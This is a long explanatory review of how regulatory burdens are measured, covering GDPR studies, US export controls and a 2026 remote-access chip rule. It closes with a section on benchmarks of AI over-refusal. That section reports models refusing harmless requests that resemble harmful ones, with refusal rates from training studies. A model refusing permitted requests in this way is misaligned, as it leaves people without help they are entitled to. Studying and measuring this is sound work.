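Janßen and colleagues had no usable comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the market, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps by developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They conclude that the law affected apps worldwide, but something unrelated to the law that removed apps everywhere could also have produced these numbers.

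An obvious possible explanation for the fall in the number of apps in Google's store is that Google removed them itself. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, point out that Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps in December 2017 and then removed those that had not been updated in time. It had also begun to act against apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. The dates fit this explanation fairly well. On March 29, 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, which looks more like a mass deletion than thousands of developers separately deciding to withdraw their apps. By the end of April it had lost half a million. Meanwhile, the number of apps in Apple's store barely changed in the second quarter of 2018 and then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million, in line with a decline that had begun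 in 2016.

Janßen and colleagues had judged that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. As further evidence, they report that apps that asked for privacy-sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none (29.7% against 15.6%). The apps that left had also received few updates. But a clean-up aimed at outdated apps and missing privacy policies would also produce both patterns.

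By late 2018 the number of new apps had also fallen by about half on Apple's store, which makes the fall harder to blame on Google. But the fall began before the law took effect. Developers who saw the GDPR coming may have given up early, or the market may have been filling up. In a survey of 650 German developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR certainly drove out some apps, but the figure of a third is better treated as an upper limit.

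An app count also mixes the GDPR's burdens with its intended effects. Kollnig and Binns describe cloned apps that copy a paid product and add advertising trackers. If the GDPR drove such an app out of the store, the law worked as intended, and no legitimate user lost anything.

### What the missing apps were worth

The apps that disappeared in the three quarters around the GDPR's start date accounted for about 3.3% of usage on average, so the public lost little when they left. Nearly all of the estimated loss comes from apps that developers never launched, and nobody can observe how popular those would have been.

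Janßen and colleagues estimate the loss with a nested logit model, a version of the logit model described earlier. It has an extra parameter, σ, for how easily one app replaces another. If σ is 1, apps are perfect substitutes and a new one merely takes users from the others. If σ is 0, apps compete with each other no more than they compete with installing nothing. The team estimated σ from how an average app's share of usage changed as the number of apps rose and fell, using new user ratings as a stand-in for usage, and got 0.36. The model then gives consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay, as

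surplus = (*M*/α) × ln[1 + (Σ exp(δ/(1 − σ)))^(1 − σ)]

where *M* is the number of Android users, δ the appeal of each app and α the weight on price. If apps are equally appealing and most people install nothing new in a given quarter, this reduces to a simple approximation:

share of surplus left ≈ (share of apps left)^(1 − σ)

With 52.8% of apps left, users keep 0.528^0.64, or about 66%, of the surplus, so they lose roughly a third. The full calculation gives a loss of 32%.

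The researchers also had to decide which apps to remove from the model. New apps launched under the GDPR attracted 45.3% less usage in total, relative to the size of the market, which is close to the 47.2% fall in their number. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would flop. If they could, higher costs would have deterred only the flops, and users would hardly have noticed. The researchers therefore treated success as pure luck and removed 47.2% of apps at random.

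The estimated loss depends heavily on that assumption. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by only 40%, which suggests that developers could partly predict which apps would succeed. A correlation of just 0.12 between an app's expected and actual appeal is enough to reproduce that drop, and including this correlation cuts the estimated loss almost in half.

| Assumption | Long-run loss of consumer surplus |
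|---|---|
| Baseline | 32% |
| Developers can predict success slightly | 17.5% |
| Apps replace each other more easily (σ = 0.75) | about 13% |
| The number of apps falls by a third, not 47.2% | about 20% |

The estimates in all four rows depend on the study's weakest assumption, that the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps. If the law caused only half of the fall, the approximation gives a loss of about 16% even when success is pure luck. The estimates also describe a distant future in which smaller generations of new apps have replaced every app from before the GDPR, so users in 2019 had lost far less.

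### Venture investment in Europe and the United States

If the GDPR discouraged new products, investors should have put less money into young technology firms. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) tested this with a difference-in-differences comparison of 24 EU countries and the US states. It used deals from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, between July 2017 and September 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Firms up to three years old lost the most. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reports that the published version of the study found a 26.1% fall in monthly deals.

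This is stronger evidence than the app counts because it has a real comparison group, but the 2018 estimates use only four months of data after the start date. The EU sample also includes Britain, which was negotiating its exit from the EU at the time, and those negotiations alone could have unsettled investors.

The weakest assumption is that the GDPR did not affect American start-ups. Some of them had European users and had to comply, which would make the measured effect too small. Investors could also move money from Europe to the United States, which would make the measured effect too large. For example, if each side has 100 deals and the law leads investors to shift 10 of Europe's to the United States, Europe loses 10 deals but the measured loss is 20.

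Later work suggests that US investors did pull back from the EU. Decarolis and Firullo (2025), in *Unlocking growth*, describe a 2025 study by Jia and co-authors that found fewer US-led deals in EU start-ups, especially new or data-driven ones. If those investors put the money into US firms instead, the earlier estimates are too high.

Yun describes a study by Kircher and Foerderer that avoids part of this problem by comparing American app start-ups that the GDPR affected with American ones that it did not. The affected firms raised less money and were more likely to close. Troubles specific to European start-ups, such as Brexit, are much less likely to explain that gap.

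### The price of data

Most firms stayed in business and kept their investors, but personal data became more troublesome to keep. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measures this burden through firms' data storage and computing with a large cloud provider. According to *GDPR reduced firms' data and computation use*, an article by Walsh from MIT's business school, the researchers compared EU firms with US firms that had no European consumers, using data from July 2015 to March 2020 and leaving out multinationals. Two years after the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than would be expected from the comparison group.

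The researchers inferred the cost of complying with a privacy law from changes in how much data firms stored relative to computing, because no invoice records that cost. Suppose firms normally cut their stored data by 5%, relative to computing, when the price of storage rises by 10%. If they cut it by 10% after a law takes effect, the law has had the same effect as a price rise of about 20%. This estimate depends on how sensitive firms are to price. If they were twice as sensitive, the same cut would imply a rise of only 10%.

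Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%, or 22% in the latest version of their paper, revised in February 2026. For the smallest firms in the sample, the law worked like a 25% tax on data. But data are a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, or $10,000 to $60,000 for a firm with costs of $10 million. News reports and reviews usually quote the rise of about 20% and leave out the rise in total costs, which is the better guide to the burden on an average firm.

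The industry figures show that a change in behaviour alone is a poor measure of burden. Manufacturers cut their stored data by 40% and software firms by 25%, yet the estimated cost of data rose less for manufacturers (18%) than for software firms (24%). Manufacturers could do without much of their data, so they gave it up easily.

The study's weakest point is that its data come from a single cloud provider, so a firm that moved customer records to its own servers would seem to have deleted them. Some firms may also have deleted data they had never needed, as the law requires. One of the four researchers, Sida Peng, works for Microsoft, which sells cloud storage, although an opponent of the law would be unlikely to pick the finding that total costs barely rose.

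### Profits and sales

Walsh cites surveys that put the cost of GDPR compliance at $1.7 million for small and midsize firms and up to $70 million for large ones. Company accounts offer a check on these estimates. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, used the accounts of 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. For each industry in each country, they calculated the share of output that went to consumers in the EU, then tested whether firms in industries with higher shares did worse from 2018 onwards. The American bank Citi funded the work.

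Frey and Presidente found no significant effect across all firms. Among technology firms, greater exposure to the GDPR was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits and no change in sales. One-off expenses and wage bills rose while ordinary operating expenses did not, which is consistent with firms buying new systems and hiring privacy staff. The fall in profits was already visible in 2017, as firms prepared to comply, and was no longer statistically significant by 2019. Frey and Presidente take this as a sign that the costs were temporary, but they have little data for 2019 and 2020.

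They had to assume that nothing else hurt firms that sell to European consumers at the same time. To guard against this, they adjusted for growth in EU industries and dropped EU firms from the main analysis, so the headline figure covers only firms outside the EU. They also checked manufacturing and mining firms, on which the GDPR should have had little effect, and found none. Even so, they do not claim that the GDPR caused the fall.

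The evidence on small firms is weaker than the article's summary suggests. The summary says that smaller companies bore the main burden, but Frey and Presidente found no difference between small and large firms when they sorted them by sales. When they sorted by number of employees, profits fell about two percentage points more for small firms, and when they sorted by assets, the effect was significant only for small firms. They warn that the database contains too few small companies to settle the matter.

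Some writers still cite outdated figures from an earlier version of this study. The 2022 working paper, which Frey and Presidente wrote with Chinchih Chen, reported that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2%. Yun quotes those figures from the working paper. Decarolis and Firullo, writing in November 2025, attribute them to the 2024 article, which no longer contains them.

### When refusing to be tracked looks like leaving

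Many studies of the GDPR rely on website traffic data, but the law changed how websites measure traffic. Analytics software can count only the visitors it is allowed to track, so people who refuse tracking drop out of the statistics even though they still read pages and buy products.

Suppose an online shop has 1,000 visits a day and its software records them all. After the GDPR takes effect, the shop has 980 visits a day, and visitors accept tracking on 90% of them. The software now records 882 visits, a fall of 11.8%, although actual visits have fallen by only 2%.

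Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied 1,084 online firms that used Adobe's analytics software. Recorded page views and revenue from EU users both fell by 12% after enforcement began. To estimate how much of the fall was a real decline and how much was visits going unrecorded, the researchers examined the browsing of users who still appeared in the data, and traffic from emails and display adverts, which the GDPR restricts directly. In an early working paper with the same main title, they attributed at least 7% of the measured fall to lost recording and at least 8% to a real decline, but could not determine which explained the other 85%.

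The difference matters because a real fall in sales is a burden on the firm, while a fall in recording means that people used their new right to refuse it. In the second case, part of the apparent cost is the privacy benefit itself.

The problem also affects comparisons between large and small firms. Yun reports that recorded revenue fell by 16.7% at smaller online shops in the Adobe data and by 7.9% at larger ones, and that the gap came from differences in obtaining consent. Recorded revenue would fall further at small shops if customers were less willing to let them track purchases, even if those customers bought as much as before.

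One solution is to follow people instead of websites. Zhao, Yildirim and Chintagunta, whose study Yun also covers, used a panel of consumers in Britain, Spain, the United States and Brazil. After the GDPR, the European panellists visited 14.9% more websites than the others and spent 44.7% more time online, the reverse of what site statistics suggest. They also used more search terms for each topic and looked at more products, so some of the extra browsing may have been time wasted looking for things that were once easier to find.

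### Where the studies agree

Yun reviewed 31 empirical studies, the widest collection so far, and most of them reached similar conclusions. Firms collected less data, investors backed fewer European start-ups, and smaller firms usually suffered more than large ones. Competition seems to have weakened too. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% after May 2018, and since small suppliers lost the most business, concentration in that market rose by 17%. By the end of 2018 websites were using as many suppliers as before, although advertising suppliers did not recover.

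Several studies in the review found that the GDPR had little or no effect. News websites with many European readers kept producing as much content as American ones. Agreements between internet networks to carry each other's traffic did not change. These results show that the GDPR did not damage everything that depends on the internet.

Yun calls the GDPR "a cautionary tale", and so many researchers agree that the verdict carries some weight. But their studies are not fully independent. Most compare the same few years around the same date, so anything else that held back European technology firms in 2018 would bias many of their results in the same direction. The studies also measure different outcomes, such as falls in deals and falls in page views, which can't be added together.

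Decarolis and Firullo reach similar conclusions in a review published with the law firm Clifford Chance and funded by Amazon, which has a clear interest in lighter data rules. The review recommends simplifying the GDPR without scrapping it. Its new material comes from interviews with privacy and compliance staff, mostly at technology firms. They said the largest and most lasting expense was working out what the law required, rather than building systems to obey it. Different national authorities read the same provisions differently, so the legal work continued.

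Those interviews also complicate the idea that small firms pay the most, since Decarolis and Firullo report that many small firms do not comply at all. A firm that ignores the law has no compliance costs, so an average across small firms understates what obeying it would cost them. The average also hides an unfair burden on the small firms that do comply, whose rivals save money by breaking the law.

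### What users got in return

The GDPR reduced tracking, at least for a while. A study of European news sites in Yun's review found that soon after the law took effect, the sites had 22% fewer third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies follow people between websites. Lukic, Miller and Skiera compared websites under the GDPR with others outside it. The average number of trackers per site rose from 12 to 19 under the law and from 12 to 21 elsewhere. The GDPR had apparently prevented two trackers per site, but someone who compared only the sites under the law, before and after it took effect, would have concluded that it added seven.

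The gains in apps were smaller. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps asking for at least one privacy-sensitive permission fell from about 50% before the GDPR to about 44% afterwards, and part of that decline continued an earlier trend. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found only limited change in tracking by outside companies. The review *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) concluded that websites, including those meant for people outside Europe, embed fewer trackers than before, but that the tracking industry works in much the same way, with fewer and larger companies in control.

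Whether people feel safer is less clear. A German study in Yun's review found no increase in trust in companies that collect data. But *Impact of the GDPR on the Global Mobile App Market*, a study of Apple's store, found that apps from outside the EU took a larger share of the top charts in EU countries after the law took effect. The shift was greatest for free apps, for categories that need a lot of data and in the countries most concerned about privacy. This suggests that the law reassured people about unfamiliar foreign products. If so, the GDPR brought a commercial benefit that studies of costs alone would miss.

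Researchers have measured the GDPR's costs better than its benefits, mainly because firms already keep records of the costs, often in dollars. Statistics on profits, deals and app launches all existed before 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the studies of profits and data costs show no privacy benefit because company accounts do not contain one. Counting cookies does not measure the benefit either, because what matters to people is the harm that tracking might do them, such as a leaked medical record or a manipulative advert. Such harm may come years later, and the victim may never learn which company was responsible.

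People's choices are a poor guide to how much they value privacy. Decarolis and Firullo cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of users accepted tracking even when the consent screen did not steer them towards it. Some may have been happy to share their data, while others may have only wanted to dismiss the banner. Janßen and colleagues had a similar problem when they added privacy to their demand model. Users appeared to prefer apps that asked for more sensitive permissions, perhaps because useful apps, such as maps, often need them.

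Janßen and colleagues then made a rough comparison in dollars, using two earlier studies that valued each sensitive permission at $0.25 to $2.50 per user per year. The average app requested 1.42 such permissions before the GDPR and 1.32 afterwards, and people use about 45 apps, so the yearly gain per user is between $1.13 (45 × 0.10 × $0.25) and $11.25. The loss from missing apps is $28.74 per user, or about $16 if developers can predict an app's success slightly. Both loss figures depend on an estimate of how users respond to prices, and the researchers say they have little confidence in that estimate. The gain covers only app permissions and leaves out everything else the law provides, including the right to have data deleted.

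Counting data breaches would come closer to measuring the harm that the GDPR prevents, but the recorded count also depends on how many breaches firms report. Frey and Presidente note that authorities recorded 121,165 breach notifications in the year to January 2021, up 19% on the year before. The GDPR obliges firms to report breaches, so reports can rise even while breaches fall.

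## Export controls and the suppliers who lost customers

The GDPR took effect for every firm in its market on the same day, so researchers had few unaffected firms for comparison. US export controls are easier to study because the government adds foreign companies to its lists in batches, and each batch affects only the suppliers that were selling to those companies.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. Its Entity List names foreign companies, universities and institutes that nobody may supply with controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. For most Chinese names, BIS refuses a licence by default. The list began in 1997 as a measure against weapons of mass destruction and now covers national security and foreign policy more broadly. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on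 Chinese Firms*, count about 1,100 Chinese names among 3,313. Before 2018, BIS never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year, but in 2024 it added 308. Other controls have grown too. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, reports that the share of US exports under some control doubled between 2010 and 2024.

The chip controls that began in October 2022 apply to products regardless of who in China is buying them. They cover advanced computing chips, the machines that make them, and some goods that foreign factories produce with American technology. BIS tightened the controls in late 2023, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied export controls to AI models.

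These rules can hurt several groups of legitimate users. American suppliers lose sales, although the rules exist partly to protect their technology. Buyers in third countries may need a licence because BIS fears that they will pass goods on to China. American firms may also no longer want to deal with Chinese companies that the rules don't target.

### From a listed customer to $130 billion

The best-known estimate of the burden on suppliers is an event study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, began with 732 Chinese organisations on the Entity List and two smaller BIS lists. They found identifiable suppliers for 92 of them in FactSet Revere, a database of suppliers and customers compiled from company filings, press releases and news reports. Share prices were available for 156 affected US suppliers. Some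 suppliers had several listed customers, or a customer whose subsidiaries BIS listed later, so the study covers 250 events between 2010 and 2022.

The researchers then estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved, using prices from 150 to 50 days before the announcement. Their basic model accounts for the return on the whole market, the gap in returns between small and large companies, and the gap in returns between cheap and expensive shares. The abnormal return is the part of each day's return that these three factors do not explain. From ten days before the announcement to 20 days after it, the abnormal returns added up to an average loss of 2.5%. Most of the fall came within the first few days, and prices did not recover during the window.

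The average supplier lost 2.5% of its value, or $857 million, which implies it was worth about $34 billion. Across 156 suppliers, that comes to $134 billion, which Crosignani and colleagues report as $130 billion.

That total is much less certain than the finding that shares fell. In a version of the model with five factors and a shorter window, the average loss was 2.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5% to 3.8%. Applied to the same 156 suppliers, that range would give a total of about $80 billion to $200 billion.

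Multiplying an average percentage by an average value can also mislead when firms differ in size. Suppose one supplier is worth $1 billion and falls 5%, while another is worth $99 billion and does not move. The true loss is $50 million. But the average fall is 2.5% and the average value is $50 billion, so multiplying them gives a loss of $1.25 billion per supplier, or $2.5 billion in total. If the researchers calculated the $857 million this way, and small suppliers fell by a larger percentage than large ones, the $130 billion is too high. Small suppliers seem likely to have fallen further, since they usually depend more on a single customer.

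The $130 billion figure also covers 12 years of listings. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrongly attributes all of it to the chip controls announced on October 7, 2022, which the study behind the figure did not measure separately. An index of the 30 largest US-listed chip companies did fall 8% after that announcement, but it later recovered.

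### Expected losses and actual losses

A fall in share price on the day of an announcement reflects investors' forecast of future losses. Suppose a customer is worth $2 billion in future profit to its supplier, and investors see a 40% chance that BIS will refuse the supplier a licence. The supplier's value drops by $800 million at once, but it will eventually lose either $2 billion or nothing, so the drop does not measure its actual loss. The drop may also reflect other fears, such as Chinese retaliation or further listings. A later recovery does not prove that the burden has gone, because unrelated good news can lift the price.

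Crosignani and colleagues therefore also checked company accounts. They compared affected suppliers with similar-sized firms in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after it.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | −25% of its average |
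| Cash flow | −20% of its average |
| Employees | −7.1% |
| Capital spending | no reliable change |

Banks also lent these suppliers less through term loans, charged them higher interest margins and gave them shorter repayment periods. The suppliers' credit lines did not change.

These results suggest that the fall in share prices was more than a passing scare. But adding the lost profits to the $130 billion would count them twice, because investors had already marked the shares down in expectation of lower profits.

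The 8.6% fall in revenue is a little surprising. Chinese companies made up an average of 9.4% of affected suppliers' customers, so a supplier with customers of equal size would have to lose nearly all its Chinese customers to lose that much revenue. The listed customers may have been unusually large, as Huawei certainly was. The choice of sample may also have contributed. When BIS listed a Chinese group several times, the researchers kept a supplier only if its shares had reacted worst to the first listing, which excluded 16 of 145 cases. They report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

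### Customers whom BIS had not listed

The suppliers gave up more business than the law required. After BIS listed one of their customers, they ended 50% to 75% more relationships with other Chinese customers than comparable exporters did. They also formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships in China.

A supplier has several reasons to over-comply like this. It may be liable if an unlisted customer resells its goods to a listed one. A customer that is lawful today may also be listed next year, and getting off the list is hard because the agencies can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, the 2025 revision of Crosignani and colleagues' paper, also suggests that a listing works as a "wake-up call" about political risk. If so, some suppliers would have left China even with full legal protection from liability.

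The problem predates the current lists. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2007 rule that required US exporters to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that certain goods were for military use in China. Small and medium-sized exporters struggled to work out which Chinese firms had military ties, and many avoided any sale that might be legally risky. As with de-risking by banks, checking an innocent customer could cost more than the sale was worth.

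The suppliers did not replace the lost customers elsewhere, at least within three years. Their number of American customers stayed about the same, and their customer numbers did not grow in Europe or among US allies in Asia. The American share of their customers rose only because the total had shrunk.

The database may exaggerate how many Chinese customers suppliers dropped, because it relies heavily on what companies disclose. A supplier might have kept selling to an unlisted Chinese firm but stopped mentioning it in public. Some of the dropped customers could also have been fronts for listed firms. Even so, the accounts show that sales did fall, and none of the study's measures captures the loss to unlisted Chinese customers.

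### Measuring the chip controls through trade

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied the controls on products but not the Entity List. They used monthly exports of 32 types of semiconductor goods from January 2017 to August 2024. Using a triple-difference method, they compared the change in sales of controlled products to China with the changes in sales of the same products to other countries and of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. A worldwide chip slump or a general slowdown in China would therefore not distort the result.

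US chip exports to China fell by about 21% on the main estimate, which is only weakly significant, and 36% on another. The trade categories are too broad to separate the advanced chips that BIS restricts from the older ones it allows, so sales of the restricted chips probably fell by much more.

By contrast, US exports of chip-making machines to China did not change significantly, while exports from the other producers in the study rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. Exports rose by 139% from the EU, 94% from Singapore and 65% from Japan, but fell by 38% from Taiwan, whose chip industry works closely with American companies.

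If US sales of machines barely changed, most of the extra European sales did not come at the expense of American firms. Chinese factories were buying more machines overall, and Bonnet and colleagues think that some were stocking up before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls. China was also subsidising new chip factories at the time, which raised demand for the machines that BIS had restricted. The researchers' method can't fully remove the effect of those subsidies.

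### A simulation of $77 billion in lost sales

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, has published a larger figure for yearly losses. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* puts the cost of a complete break with the Chinese market at $77 billion in the first year. The calculation is short. China bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024, and US firms supplied 50.7% of them:

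$151.3 billion × 0.507 = $76.7 billion

The $77 billion is the total of US chip sales to China, which the scenario assumes would fall to zero under a full ban. ITIF acknowledges that no such ban exists. Its scenario for the Entity List assumes a loss of 10% of those sales, or $7.7 billion.

ITIF gets its other results by multiplying the lost sales by fixed ratios. US chip companies spend 17.7% of revenue on research and development, so ITIF estimates that this spending would fall by about $14 billion. It also estimates that more than 80,000 jobs would be lost in the industry and almost 500,000 elsewhere. These figures are a reasonable guide to how much US companies have at stake in China, but they are not evidence of what the existing controls have cost.

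Actual research spending has risen. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined 30 leading chip companies and used their investor calls to identify which ones the controls affected. Affected companies spent 68% more on research in the two years after October 2022 than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, both groups had raised research spending by about 30%.

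The CSIS findings are good evidence that the controls did not cause a collapse in research, but weak evidence that they did no harm. The 2022 controls hit hardest the companies that sold chips and machines for AI data centres, and demand for these products rose sharply soon afterwards. CSIS names this AI boom as a likely reason research did not collapse. Without the controls, the companies' research spending might have grown by 80%. The New York Fed study, which covers more industries and a longer period, also found no reliable fall in long-term investment, although profits and jobs suffered.

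### Whether the controls achieve their aim

The controls hurt the companies that BIS lists. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compared 149 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by an average of 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The revenue loss grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020.

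The firms' solvency did not change significantly, but the sample was unlikely to reveal a change. It included only firms with at least three years of accounts after their listing, which excluded any that quickly went bankrupt. Albertson and colleagues found usable data for only 149 of 1,227 Chinese names. Some of these firms may also have faced other US measures, such as investment bans, whose effects would be included in the estimates.

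These results can be reconciled with the New York Fed study, even though listed firms in that study found new Chinese suppliers and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. The number of suppliers doesn't measure the quality of what they supply, and a phone maker that replaces an American chip with a worse one may still lose its customers.

A company can also shrink without its country falling behind in technology, and Albertson and colleagues say their results do not address the spread of technology to China. The study by Liu and colleagues comes closer to addressing that question. BIS had planned to apply its 2007 rule to 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped goods.

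The rule cut the value of controlled products that previous buyers imported from the United States by about 90%. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost American supply. But the same firms raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%, and their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled patent applications related to the controlled products.

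The 18 categories are an unusually good comparison group, but BIS did not choose them at random. It looked at how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it. Chinese authorities may have given extra support to research on the products most useful to the military, regardless of what BIS did. More patents also don't prove that firms could make what they had once imported. The most advanced chips may be much harder to replace than the goods of 2007, because they depend on machines that very few companies can build.

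CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of the New York Fed researchers, defends export controls but agrees that they cost American companies money. It argues that what matters is those companies' position relative to foreign competitors. If controls block both American and foreign sources, China reaches the frontier later and American firms keep their lead. If foreign firms supply China instead, the United States loses the sales and China still gets the technology. By that standard, the surge in European and Japanese machine sales counts against the early chip controls, but not against controls that allies also adopt.

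Critics often point to the 7-nanometre chip that Huawei and its Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced despite the controls. *Collateral Damage* notes that factories can make such chips with machines that the controls never covered, so the controls could not realistically be expected to prevent them indefinitely. None of these studies can show how advanced Chinese chips would be today without the controls.

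### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A company can use an advanced chip without importing it, by renting time on one in a foreign data centre. On November 19, 2026, BIS introduced a rule whose stated purpose is to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains when a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world. The supplier needs one if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.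 By its published specifications, an Nvidia H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 of these chips. Data centres that share work as a single network count together.

The test depends on who owns the customer, not on what the customer wants to compute. Suppose a Norwegian data centre rents out 11 million units to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. One of them, a carmaker that simulates crash tests, asks for 2 million more, which would take the centre over the threshold. The operator might well turn the carmaker away to avoid applying for a licence, even though crash tests pose no military threat. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves such customers from the rest, which would also cost money.

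Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies based in the United States. A Brazilian cloud company with no Chinese customers could therefore face a delay that an American competitor in the same city avoids.

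BIS's announcement does not estimate what the rule will cost lawful cloud customers, and any estimate will depend on what the rule is compared with. The same document repeals most of a January 2025 rule that would have required licences across much of the world. Some buyers are better off than they would have been under that rule. But BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, so in practice the new requirements add to those buyers' burden.

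If operators start turning lawful customers away to stay under the threshold of 12 million units, an unusual number of data centres should end up just below it. Researchers could use the size of that cluster to estimate how much computing the rule deterred, provided that operators disclose how much they rent to companies with Chinese parents. Operators could include those figures in public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

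## Tests that count wrongly refused requests

Over-refusal, in which a model declines a request that it should have answered, is one of the easiest burdens to measure, because anyone with access to a model can send it a harmless request and see whether it refuses. The burden of the chip controls is harder to measure, since nobody can observe how the years after October 2022 would have gone without them. Academics have built many tests for over-refusal, and companies run their own, as Anthropic does for its system cards. However, a refusal rate alone doesn't measure burden, because it depends heavily on which requests the testers chose.

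### How a refusal test works

Testers start with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *Refuse without Refusal*). They add harmful requests that use similar words, such as how to blow up a house. Without the harmful requests, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

A judge, usually another AI model, then sorts the answers, though some testers just search for phrases such as "I can't help with that". The judge for OR-Bench, a widely used test, labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal towards the over-refusal rate. Other judges also have a category for partial help. The scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) runs from 1 for a full answer, through 2 for a hedged or incomplete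 one, to 5 for a reply that lectures the user or refuses even safe related requests.

Some testers combine recall (here, the share of harmful prompts refused) and the false positive rate in a measure called Youden's J:

J = recall − false positive rate

If a model refuses 25 of 250 harmless prompts and 180 of 200 harmful ones, its false positive rate is 10%, its recall is 90% and J is 0.8. J is 0 for a model that refuses every prompt or answers every prompt.

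XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, all written by hand. It showed that models refused plainly safe requests that resembled unsafe ones on the surface. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 machine-written prompts. Across the 32 models tested, safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer set, FalseReject, and scores the responses with both an AI judge and phrase matching.

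The older tests have become too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sending 7,664 prompts from ten public tests to six models, which scored close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal sets. The researchers then sent the refused prompts, except the harmful ones, four more times each. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts were refused on some of these tries and answered on others, so the result of a test that sends each prompt only once depends partly on chance.

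### Why models refuse harmless requests

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tracked three small open models through this kind of training. Refusals of harmful prompts rose together with refusals of harmless lookalikes, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Two of the models ended up refusing more than 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of lookalikes passed 20%.

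Lu and colleagues explain this with a formula for how training on one request, *x*, affects another, *x*′:

change in the chance of refusing *x*′ ∝ K(*x*′, *x*)

K measures how much a training step on *x* changes the model's response to *x*′. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them throughout training, so a model that learned to refuse the harmful prompts also learned to refuse the harmless ones.

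Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the wording that leads safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests. They used GPT-4o to make harmful requests from a training set harmless. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet "legally and securely". Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 refused about 4% of these harmless requests. Afterwards it refused 71%, or 45% when the researchers reworded them to be much less like the originals. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests containing harmless phrases from the harmful training examples, possibly even phrases as ordinary as "Can you help me".

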